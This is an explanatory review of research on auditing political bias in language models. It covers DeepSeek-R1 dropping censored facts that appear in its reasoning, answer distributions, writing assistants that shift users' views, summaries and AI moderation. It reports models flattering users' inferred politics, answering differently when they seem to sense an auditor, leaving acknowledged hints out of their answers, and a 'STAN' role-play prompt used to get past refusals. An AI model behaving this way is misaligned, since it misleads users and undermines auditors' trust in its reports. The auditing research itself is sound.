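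Recording "both" is also a very coarse measure of coverage, because an answer needs only one argument from each side to qualify. The invented answer with six arguments for the immigration bill and three against would count as two-sided.

Including both sides does not always make an answer better. The Decoder objects that some right-wing positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The test counts Gemini's answer as more balanced, but many people would say the other models were right to leave that argument out. The results for each question are therefore more informative than the overall percentages, because they let readers decide for themselves whether a second side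 was missing.

### Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can check the answer against that reasoning. If the answer omits a fact that appears in the reasoning, the model was able to produce that fact.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, applied this method to DeepSeek-R1. From an archive of material censored in China they took 646 topics, and in February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. They then counted how many of the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

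relevance score = (topic keywords in the answer / topic keywords in the reasoning) × 100

R1 returned an error or a blank for 12 topics. For another 72 (about 11%), the score was zero, meaning the reasoning contained at least one keyword but the answer contained none. These silent omissions were six times as common as outright blocks, and most were on topics involving criticism of the Chinese government or calls for collective action.

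Qiu and colleagues found no zero scores among 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. Twenty topics are too few to prove much, because even if R1 dropped every keyword on 11% of ordinary topics, a sample of that size would contain no zero scores about one time in ten. Scores on the sensitive topics were also lower overall, which is better evidence of a difference.

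Counting keywords is crude, because an answer can discuss a protest without naming it, or name it and leave out what happened. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and treated V3's response as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "transparency" and "government". But V3 may have restrictions of its own. The list of missing words also includes "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which suggests that V3 may have been reviewing the reasoning as a piece of writing instead of answering the question. The 72 zero scores are stronger evidence than these word lists.

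The method also fails if the omission happens before the reasoning starts. *R1dacted* (2025) found that R1's censored answers typically came with no reasoning, only a refusal or a stock positive statement about China. In an example from *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), R1 was supposed to simulate survey answers but left its reasoning blank and praised the Communist Party's support for the arts. With no reasoning to compare, an auditor has to use an outside reference set.

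*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that even when R1 writes out its reasoning, the answer does not always follow from it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), researchers planted hints in exam questions, and 23.7% of the time R1 acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but did not mention it in the answer. Those omissions were unrelated to Chinese politics. Reasoning also contains false starts and rejected ideas that a good answer should leave out.

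A difference between R1's reasoning and its answer is good evidence that the model produced something the user did not receive, but it does not reliably show why. The omission could result from Chinese rules on what models may write, a filter or ordinary summarising. To test whether politics plays a part, an auditor could ask R1 about protests in many countries, using the same wording apart from the country's name, and check whether the answers omit more of the reasoning when the country is China.

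## What does the spread of a model's answers reveal that one answer does not?

An answer can include every argument on an auditor's list and still be one that the model rarely gives. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether parliament should pass the immigration bill, and it says yes. It might say yes to nearly everyone, to half the people who ask, or only to people who sound like supporters. An auditor cannot tell which from one answer, and needs the whole distribution of answers across many repetitions, wordings and users.

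### Why answers vary, and how to sample them

Chance alone can decide which side a single answer takes. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) put 107 debated issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website to language models. Half of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about taking down historic statues were for and half were against. But for 39% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. A single answer would have been a good guide in those cases, but nobody could have known which cases they were without repeating the question.

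Wording also matters, even when it is not politically loaded. All five models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on every issue favoured the "pro" side over the "con" side on most issues (58% to 79%, depending on the model). This may partly reflect a tendency to agree. If so, a chatbot would support a bill more often when users ask whether to pass it than when they ask whether to reject it.

Triedman and Shmatikov used six neutral wordings for each issue and ran each wording 15 times, which gave them 90 answers. Ninety runs of one wording would have given a more precise estimate for that wording and no information about any other. For the immigration bill, an auditor could:

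1. Write several neutral wordings, half asking whether parliament should pass the bill and half asking whether it should reject it.
2. Run each wording many times, always in a new conversation.
3. Repeat this with users who reveal different things about themselves.
4. Sort the answers into favour, neutral, oppose and refusal, and count the shares for each wording and each kind of user before combining them.

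The distribution of a model's responses should include refusals as a separate category. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83% of the time, so a distribution without refusals would describe only about a sixth of its responses.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Suppose the auditor finds that the chatbot's answers differ from the public's views as follows:

| | Favour | Neutral | Oppose |
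|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Public | 45% | 15% | 40% |

The Wasserstein distance measures how much one distribution would have to change to match the other. It multiplies each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves, and takes the smallest total that makes the two distributions match. Here 35% of the chatbot's answers would have to move two steps, from "favour" to "oppose", so the distance is 0.35 × 2 = 0.70.

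For ordered options one step apart, the formula is:

W = Σ |F(i) − G(i)|

F(i) is the share of the chatbot's answers at option i or earlier, G(i) is the same share for the public, and the sum covers every option except the last. The chatbot's running totals are 0.80 and 0.95, and the public's are 0.45 and 0.60:

W = |0.80 − 0.45| + |0.95 − 0.60| = 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70

The largest possible distance is 2, when one distribution is entirely "favour" and the other entirely "oppose". Dividing by this maximum gives 0.35.

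The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far answers have to move, as well as what share of them move. If the public were instead 45% in favour, 50% neutral and 5% opposed, 35% of the chatbot's answers would still have to move, but only by one step. The distance would fall to 0.35 because the chatbot would be closer to the public, while a measure that counted only the share of answers that move would not change. This assumes the steps are equal, but "neutral" may be nearer to one side than the other.

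The Wasserstein distance does not show in which direction a chatbot differs from the public. A chatbot that favours the bill 10% of the time and opposes it 75% of the time is also 0.70 from the public. An auditor should therefore report the average position as well. If "favour" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "oppose" as −1, the public's average is 0.05, the first chatbot's is 0.75 and the second's is −0.65.

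A model's average answer can be misleading by itself. A model that always says "neutral" and one that says "favour" half the time and "oppose" the other half both average 0, even though only the second ever takes a side. The Wasserstein distance between their answer distributions is 1, half the maximum. For this reason, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), which tests how well models predict survey results, compares averages, spreads and Wasserstein distances.

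*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how three very different models can all average 5 on a ten-point abortion scale. One declines every question, which testers usually score at the midpoint, one always gives a balanced answer, and one agrees with each user. Even the full distribution of answers could be identical for the model that agrees with every user and a model that picks sides at random. To tell those two apart, testers would have to count the answers separately for each kind of user.

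### Which distribution would be right?

A model's distance from the public's views is a fault only if the model ought to match them. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) assumes it should and treats people's own answers as the "ground truth". Matching the public could help keep debate varied, because each view would appear about as often as people hold it. But a view held by 2% of people would almost never appear, and unpopular views most need protection. The model would also repeat the public's factual mistakes, and somebody would have to choose which country's public to match.

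Experts' views are a better target for factual questions, such as whether short deadlines cause more wrongful refusals of asylum, but experts have no special authority on whether a 10-day deadline is fair. Even a target based on accuracy may not be politically neutral. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found a left lean in scoring programs trained to rate truthful answers higher.

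Splitting a model's answers equally between supporters and opponents of the bill would give both sides the same exposure, however many people agree with them. This protects small groups, but someone must decide which positions count as sides, and on a settled question half the answers would support a false claim.

The model's remaining option is to take no side with anyone. That puts the least pressure on listeners' opinions, but it cannot apply to leaflets, which have to take the user's side.

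The right target for a model's answers depends on the question. Before collecting any data, Timoneda set the target at the middle of the scale for abortion and Catalan independence, and at the top for accepting climate science and condemning Nazism. A control question about pineapple on pizza had no target. Setting targets by question is more sensible than using one target for everything, although people will disagree about which questions are settled.

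### When the asker's politics change the answer

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much a model's political answers depend on who is asking. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The multiple-choice questions came from the Political Compass Test, which places people on economic and social scales; a political quiz from the Pew Research Center; and Pew's surveys of Americans, which supplied 1,540 questions.

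For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. They calculated the Wasserstein distance from each model's answer to each party's distribution, and recorded which party was closer. When given no information about the user, all six models leaned left on all three sources. On the full set of survey questions, their answers were closer to the Democrats' answers 57% to 63% of the time.

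They then took the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most and, changing nothing else, added a sentence before each one, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| What the user said | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing about themselves | 70–77% |
| That they were a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| That they were a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

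The conservative sentence cut the share of Democrat-leaning answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. All six models moved to the Republican side on the survey questions, and all except GPT-4o moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass.

The shift towards Republicans was about eight times the shift towards Democrats (0.081 against 0.010 in average Wasserstein distance). The imbalance is well established, because it appeared in every model and in repeat runs. The eightfold figure is much less certain, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the shift towards Democrats almost disappeared. The imbalance is smaller in percentage points, at 28 to 62 points against 10 to 17. Models that start on the left also have less room to move left.

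Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that a standard political test already implies a left-leaning user. For 30 of the questions, they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. With no information about the user, the models named Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, close to the 87% when the user identified as a progressive. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely user mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar role.

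Reacting to auditors may explain some of the models' left lean, but not all of it. When the models rated the likely asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly the middle. Introducing the user as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree also changed the answers very little. So people who say nothing about their politics probably get left-leaning answers too.

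The models may also have treated the conservative sentence as a request to answer like a conservative, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly played some part. Their question about what the asker wanted to hear cannot rule it out, because a model that treated the sentence as a request would also name the Republican option.

### Identity and opinion have separate effects

A user can reveal their politics by saying who they are or by saying what they think. Fu, Meng and colleagues tested the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (August 2026). They wrote 450 short news items on divisive policy questions and asked 13 models to comment on them. Some requests described the user as a member of a political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", some included a first-person opinion with no hint of who held it, and some included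 both or neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, rated each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

The group description alone moved all 13 models towards that group's expected politics. But the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). Answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing identities, yet moved slightly away from users' stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's answers differed by only 4.6 points between identities but by 10.3 between opinions. Kimi would therefore appear fairly resistant in a sycophancy test that used only opinions.

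Sycophancy towards an identity was also harder to notice. The judges found that comments left out one side's facts or arguments 9% of the time when the user revealed nothing, 20% when the request gave an identity, and 28% when it gave an opinion. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because human ratings of 100 of the comments agreed only moderately with the judges'. The instructions also described each comment as being for a user with that background, which may have encouraged the models to tailor it.

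Timoneda's experiment was closer to ordinary conversation. In 7,500 scripted conversations, users let their views on a topic emerge through small talk, asked about it and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the models behaved in four different ways:

- GPT-5.5 usually answered and moved towards each user's view.
- Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with almost everyone.
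- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, but did not move towards their view.
- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

Grok also adapted its answers about gun control to users who had discussed only abortion. An older version, Grok 3, had accommodated liberals on abortion as well, so the results of auditing one version may not hold for the next. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six models gave firm answers to every user. All six readily agreed with users about pizza, which suggests that their restraint on politics comes from how developers built them, not from an inability to adapt. Timoneda calls the models deployed systems but accessed them through developer APIs or ran them locally, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

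Newer models still adapt their answers to the user's politics. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models a short biography of the user, answers for liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The gap for Qwen 3.6 was more than twice as large. Race, gender, age and education made little difference when the biography stated the user's politics.

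### Does adapting to the user help?

Some adaptation to the reader is useful. A chatbot can explain the bill to a farmer by describing its effect on seasonal workers, and to a lawyer by describing its effect on the courts. Both still learn what the bill does. If the chatbot instead tells one that the bill is good and the other that it is bad, its answers mostly reflect what it has inferred about each of them.

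This kind of agreement can get a perfect score in an audit. If a chatbot told every resident what they already thought, 45% would hear that the bill was good, 15% would get a neutral answer and 40% would hear that it was bad. The Wasserstein distance between the chatbot's answers and public opinion would be zero, even though no one would hear a view they did not already hold.

People who want help with their own case can ask for it, and a model's guess based on their identity can work against them. When Fu and colleagues described a user as a "Committed Conservative" who then expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B moved almost seven points to the right. A conservative who opposes the immigration bill could similarly get the answer the model predicts conservatives want.

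It is less clear how much this narrows what people hear overall, because none of these experiments tracked what real users went on to read or believe.

### The positions a model will write for

A model's usual position is different from the range of positions it will argue. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) measured this range, which they call the model's Overton window, after the political term for the ideas a society finds acceptable. They told 27 models to adopt eight extreme political identities and write short essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate how far each essay agreed with its statement, then calculated how much of the compass each model's positions covered.

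Coverage ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's default position was clearly left-wing and socially liberal, but it would argue for many other positions on request. DeepSeek-R1 was close to the centre by default and covered only 1.3%. Gemini's wide range may matter more than its lean to a resident who wants a leaflet, while the default matters more to someone who asks what to think about the bill.

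Few models would argue for strongly authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. A model with a small range may be unwilling to argue for other positions, or it may be a weak model that is bad at playing a role. The researchers set the models to give their most predictable answer and did not repeat the essays, so they measured the outer limits of what a model would write but not how often it would take each position.

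In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured how often models take each position in realistic writing tasks. They collected thousands of requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as "write a blog about", and turned them into templates by replacing the subject with one of 212 political issues. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which gave 2.49 million prompts in total. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses to each prompt, so each model wrote 5,000 texts for every version of every issue. Llama 3.1 70B then classified each text as positive, negative or neutral about the issue.

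Even when the request was neutral, each of the eight models took the same position in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of issues. Sometimes that position was neutral, as on the ethics of abortion. But GPT-4o-mini was mostly positive or mostly negative on 111 of the 212 issues. It consistently promoted gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans. Some of its other consistent positions, such as opposition to domestic violence, are ones that nearly everyone would want.

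The models usually followed a request to be positive or negative, though often with reservations. For 77 issues, most of GPT-4o-mini's positive texts also mentioned drawbacks. The more positive the model was about an issue by default, the harder it was to get a wholly negative text. A model's own lean can therefore affect a leaflet even when the user has said which side to take. The models date from 2024, so these figures are out of date, but the method is much closer to real use than a quiz.

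### Why questionnaires mislead

Early research on political bias mostly gave models multiple-choice questionnaires. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for example, tested 43 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that most leaned left or centre-left. Its prompts told models to pick one of the listed options and, to get past refusals, to play a character called STAN, who ignores the usual rules. A model's answers about immigration while playing STAN are poor evidence of what it would tell an ordinary user.

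A forced choice hides refusals and caveats, and models may choose differently when they can write freely. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the two formats, seven open models took the same side in both in only 71% of matched cases. The format also affects what models infer about the user. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely user, 91% of the descriptions cited the multiple-choice survey format as the clue.

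The questions can be lopsided too. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements on the Political Compass Test where agreeing is right-wing and 20 where it is left-wing. A model that agreed with everything would score as right-wing. This imbalance distorts the size of the lean the test measures, but it does not explain the lean, since models generally score as left-wing.

Questions about real decisions are an improvement on general political questionnaires. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models clustered around the centre-left in all three countries. But most of the models were small and old, and in the Dutch and Norwegian tests they could answer only "for" or "against". According to Timoneda's summary,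 *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A left-wing score on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what a model would say about a particular bill.

### When every major model leans the same way

Several of these studies found similar leans across companies. In IssueBench, the positions of any two models were almost identical on average. On 17 of 20 issues for which Röttger and colleagues had opinion data, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. They were more one-sided than the voters of either party on 10 issues. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, for instance, while the models clearly opposed it. (The voter data came from volunteers on a website, who may not be typical.)

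A developer's home country seems to make less difference than one might expect. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models with the parties in Germany's parliament and found that all the models leaned left, wherever they were developed, and that larger models leaned further. The clearest exceptions in IssueBench concerned China. Alibaba's Qwen was often neutral about Chinese internet restrictions and mostly positive about China's political system, while the other models were more critical.

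The similarity between models has limits. The five models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on all 107 issues agreed almost completely on 26 and disagreed strongly on 12. One of the 26 was whether AI is good for society, which every model affirmed every time. Timoneda's results for abortion also show that models with similar leans can treat the same user very differently.

Agreement between models is not always suspicious either, because they should agree when nearly every informed person would give the same answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that evidence of excessive agreement can almost disappear when researchers change the models, the questions or the amount of agreement they expect by chance. Anyone who claims that models agree too much should therefore state how much agreement would be appropriate.

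Comparing models with each other will not reveal a lean they share on a contested question. If three chatbots each favour the immigration bill 80% of the time, the distance between any two of them is zero, but each is 0.70 from the public. Switching between them would not help a resident find another view. An ordinary web search might help, since *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites research in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than basic searches did.

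A shared lean can also make an opinion look better supported than it is. If the resident asked all three chatbots about the bill, they would all favour it about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Three randomly chosen members of the public would all favour it only 9% of the time. The resident could easily mistake the chatbots' agreement for three independent opinions.

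## How does a model's bias reach what people write, read and publish?

A model's political bias affects public debate only if it changes what somebody writes, reads or publishes. This can happen when people write with a model's help, when they ask it questions, when it rewrites or summarises other people's words, and when a platform uses it to moderate posts. The strongest evidence comes from experiments on writing help. There is much less evidence on moderation, although moderation can restrict expression most directly.

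### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest were in two groups and had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

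People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so they were not simply accepting text to get the job done. The effect was larger when people hurried. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

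The writers' own views shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was small by the usual convention for both assistants, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation) of 0.22 for the favourable one and 0.19 for the critical one. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it called its suggestions unbalanced.

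Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, later ran two more experiments with colleagues at Cornell University on more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting by felons. More than 2,500 people took part in total, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favored. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded participants' views weeks before the writing task, so they could compare each person's views before and after, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

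The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions. An auditor who examined only the finished essays would therefore miss part of the effect. Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people before and after the task that the AI was biased, "and nothing helped".

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why people feel in control of the text while the assistant influences it. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but a slanted assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A supporter of the immigration bill could agree with every suggestion about cost and never consider the extra judges. This explanation fits the finding, but the study was not designed to prove cause and effect.

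### Ordinary assistants also change how writers come across

All of these assistants had instructions to take a side. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants without such instructions. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK wrote paragraphs on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's bullet points, full paragraph or rating of the proposition. The writers could edit that version until it reflected their opinion. Then 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

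Readers rated the same writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, when AI had helped with the writing. They also rated the writers as 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry, and their paragraphs as 23.4 points more informative. The distortions were smaller but still present when the model only rewrote a finished paragraph. No two models produced significant distortions in opposite directions, so switching models would probably not help much.

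Making writers sound more extreme affects their interest in saying what they mean, though it is not in itself a political bias, because it can happen to supporters and opponents alike. On average, writers rated the acceptability of AI making their political stance seem more extreme at 35 out of 100. Yet they edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. This could reflect carelessness or people finding words for a view they had struggled to express, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

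Röttger and colleagues also tried to remove the distortion. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred its text. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's stance cut the effect from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect fell to 3.4 points when the model wrote several drafts and a program trained on the readers' ratings picked the one closest to how the writer's own text would have come across. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's version also fell, from 59% to 49%, partly because the chosen drafts made them sound less confident and less clear. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has little reason to adopt this method.

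### When different writers sound alike

Texts written with a model's help also resemble each other more. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026), a study of changes in academic writing, summarises several earlier experiments on this. In one, by Padmakumar and He, writing with a model made different authors' argumentative essays less diverse. In another, by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model made stories individually better but more similar to one another.

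In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a holiday, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). Indians' writing moved towards Americans' natural style more than Americans' writing moved towards Indians'.

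These averages are less certain than they look, because the 6,960 comparisons behind them come from only 118 people. The topics were also not political. But if suggestions can change what people write about their own festivals, they could plausibly change what people argue about a bill, on which many have less to say.

Some of the convergence comes from AI helping weaker writers. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI help added 18.3 points to the perceived confidence of writers who had seemed unsure, but only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. A resident with little schooling may get a fairer hearing with this help, and public debate then gains a participant, even if the resident's leaflet sounds like everyone else's.

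*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a way to measure what an individual writer loses. A program learns to recognise authors from their original messages, then tries again after an assistant has rewritten them. The Idiolect Erasure Rate is the drop in its accuracy:

erasure rate = accuracy on originals − accuracy on rewritten messages

If the program identifies the right author for 80% of the originals and 50% of the rewritten messages, the rate is the difference, 30 percentage points. Being harder to identify is a loss for a columnist, but it could protect a dissident who needs to stay anonymous.

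### Asking a biased chatbot

Chatbots can also influence people who come to them for information or advice. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that had been given liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. The participants did not know that the chatbot might be biased. They discussed obscure topics with it, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and then played a mayor dividing a budget between four services.

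On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved in whichever direction the chatbot leaned, and the liberal chatbot reduced Republicans' support. The budget task produced clear changes as well. These are the average changes, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned against their own party:

| | Public safety | Veterans | Education | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | +3.0 | +5.5 | −5.7 | −2.7 |
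| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | −6.6 | −1.8 | +5.0 | +3.4 |

Of the people who used a biased chatbot, 54% recognised the bias. It influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not, though the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. People who said they knew more than most about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but the evidence for this is weak.

On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the neutral chatbot also moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. The neutral chatbot may have had a lean that its instructions did not remove. But every participant used a chatbot, so people might equally have become more favorable to these policies just by learning about them.

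The biased and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, such as repetition and appeals to values, but they differed in framing. The conservative chatbot talked about safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. An auditor who looked only for manipulative techniques would have found little difference between the chatbots.

In large experiments in 2025, researchers told models to change people's minds. The results help estimate what a campaign could achieve with a chatbot, but they are weak evidence about a model that leans politically without being told to persuade. The study by Fisher and colleagues is closer to ordinary use because participants directed the conversation, though the chatbots still had partisan instructions. Röttger's study is closer still, because the assistants' only task was to express the writer's own opinion.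 In a test with 7,996 readers, the assistants' paragraphs still moved people 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. Where the AI had barely changed how the writer came across, its paragraphs were not significantly more persuasive.

### When a model rewrites or summarises a speaker

People often write a text themselves and ask a model only to tidy it up. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied this with 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert, and the researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, whereas the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction.

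That comparison uses numerical representations of the texts, which can pick up style as well as opinion. The examples are more convincing. One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the student's conclusion but reversed the reason for it, so a student who skimmed the correction could easily have submitted an argument that made no sense.

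In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among people without access. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model. People with no strong opinion may have been the most likely to rely heavily on it, which would explain some of the difference.

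This result seems to contradict Röttger's, in which AI made people sound more extreme, but the tasks differed. Röttger's models were given the writer's position and had to argue it, while the heavy users in the other study could give the model an open question. A supporter of the immigration bill might therefore get an overstated leaflet if they state their position and an evasive one if they give only the topic.

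Summaries can misrepresent speakers who never chose to use a model. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that all the models it tested under-represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate when summarising European Parliament debates. This technical fault would become a political one if parties always spoke in the same order. Giving the summarising process more structure largely fixed the fault and revealed that Claude models covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more fully than speeches by other parties, which the fault had hidden.

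*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports a different pattern for news. Models summarised equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, so each leaning should have made up about a third of the result, but centrist views made up between 4% and 22%. Llama 3 models leaned right, with right-wing views at 50% to 56%, while smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left. These figures depend on how accurately the researchers labelled each summary's politics, which is difficult to do. Even so, they are a good reason not to assume a model that leans left on a questionnaire will slant its summaries the same way.

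Translation could alter a speaker's position in similar ways, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Models that decide what stays online

Moderation is the most direct restriction of the four. When a platform removes a post, the author loses the audience for something they have already said. A writer can delete a bad suggestion and a reader can check a doubtful summary, but the author of a removed post cannot pick a different model to judge it. The people who would have read the post also lose the chance to, usually without knowing. Ranking can have a milder version of the same effect when a platform shows a post to almost nobody. The post is still online, but its author may never find out how few people were shown it.

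Platforms are giving AI more of their content review. Meta says AI does half of its review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The 90% in that headline refers to the review workload for specific formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times.

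The evidence on whether such systems treat political sides equally is indirect. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models judge hateful content while playing fictional people with extreme political views. The political role hardly changed overall accuracy but did change which content the models called harmful. In a test with political targets, models tended to defend their assigned side and play down harmful content aimed at the other.

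Platforms are unlikely to tell their moderation systems to act as extremists, so this does not show how a model behaves by default. But it does show that accuracy is a poor test of fairness. Suppose two moderation systems each judge 1,000 posts about the immigration bill, half from supporters and half from opponents. Each makes 100 mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. But one makes 50 mistakes on each side, while the other makes 90 on supporters' posts and 10 on opponents'.

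There is some evidence that models are biased even without an assigned role. Civelli and colleagues cite earlier research in which models picked up political leanings from their training text and, as a result, treated identity groups unequally. In the name-swapping test by Elbouanani and colleagues, models favoured left-wing politicians. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models assess a text differently when told its author's nationality. None of these tasks involved deciding whether to remove a post. A more direct audit would swap party names in posts and compare how often the system removes each version.

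*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services and found that they relied heavily on words for identity groups. The services often flagged posts that defended a group, because those posts named it, and missed hateful posts that used coded language. Such a service might remove a post reading "Muslims are not invaders" and leave up an insult aimed at Muslims that doesn't name them. Even though it applies the same rule to everyone, its mistakes could fall mostly on one side of a debate about asylum.

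Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they should leave up (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that everyone is subject to the same rules and called claims of political enforcement "baseless". It said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The complaints and the figures could both be accurate, because an average does not show whose posts the remaining mistakes affect. Meta could settle the question of political bias by publishing error rates for comparable posts from different political sides.

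### Do people censor themselves?

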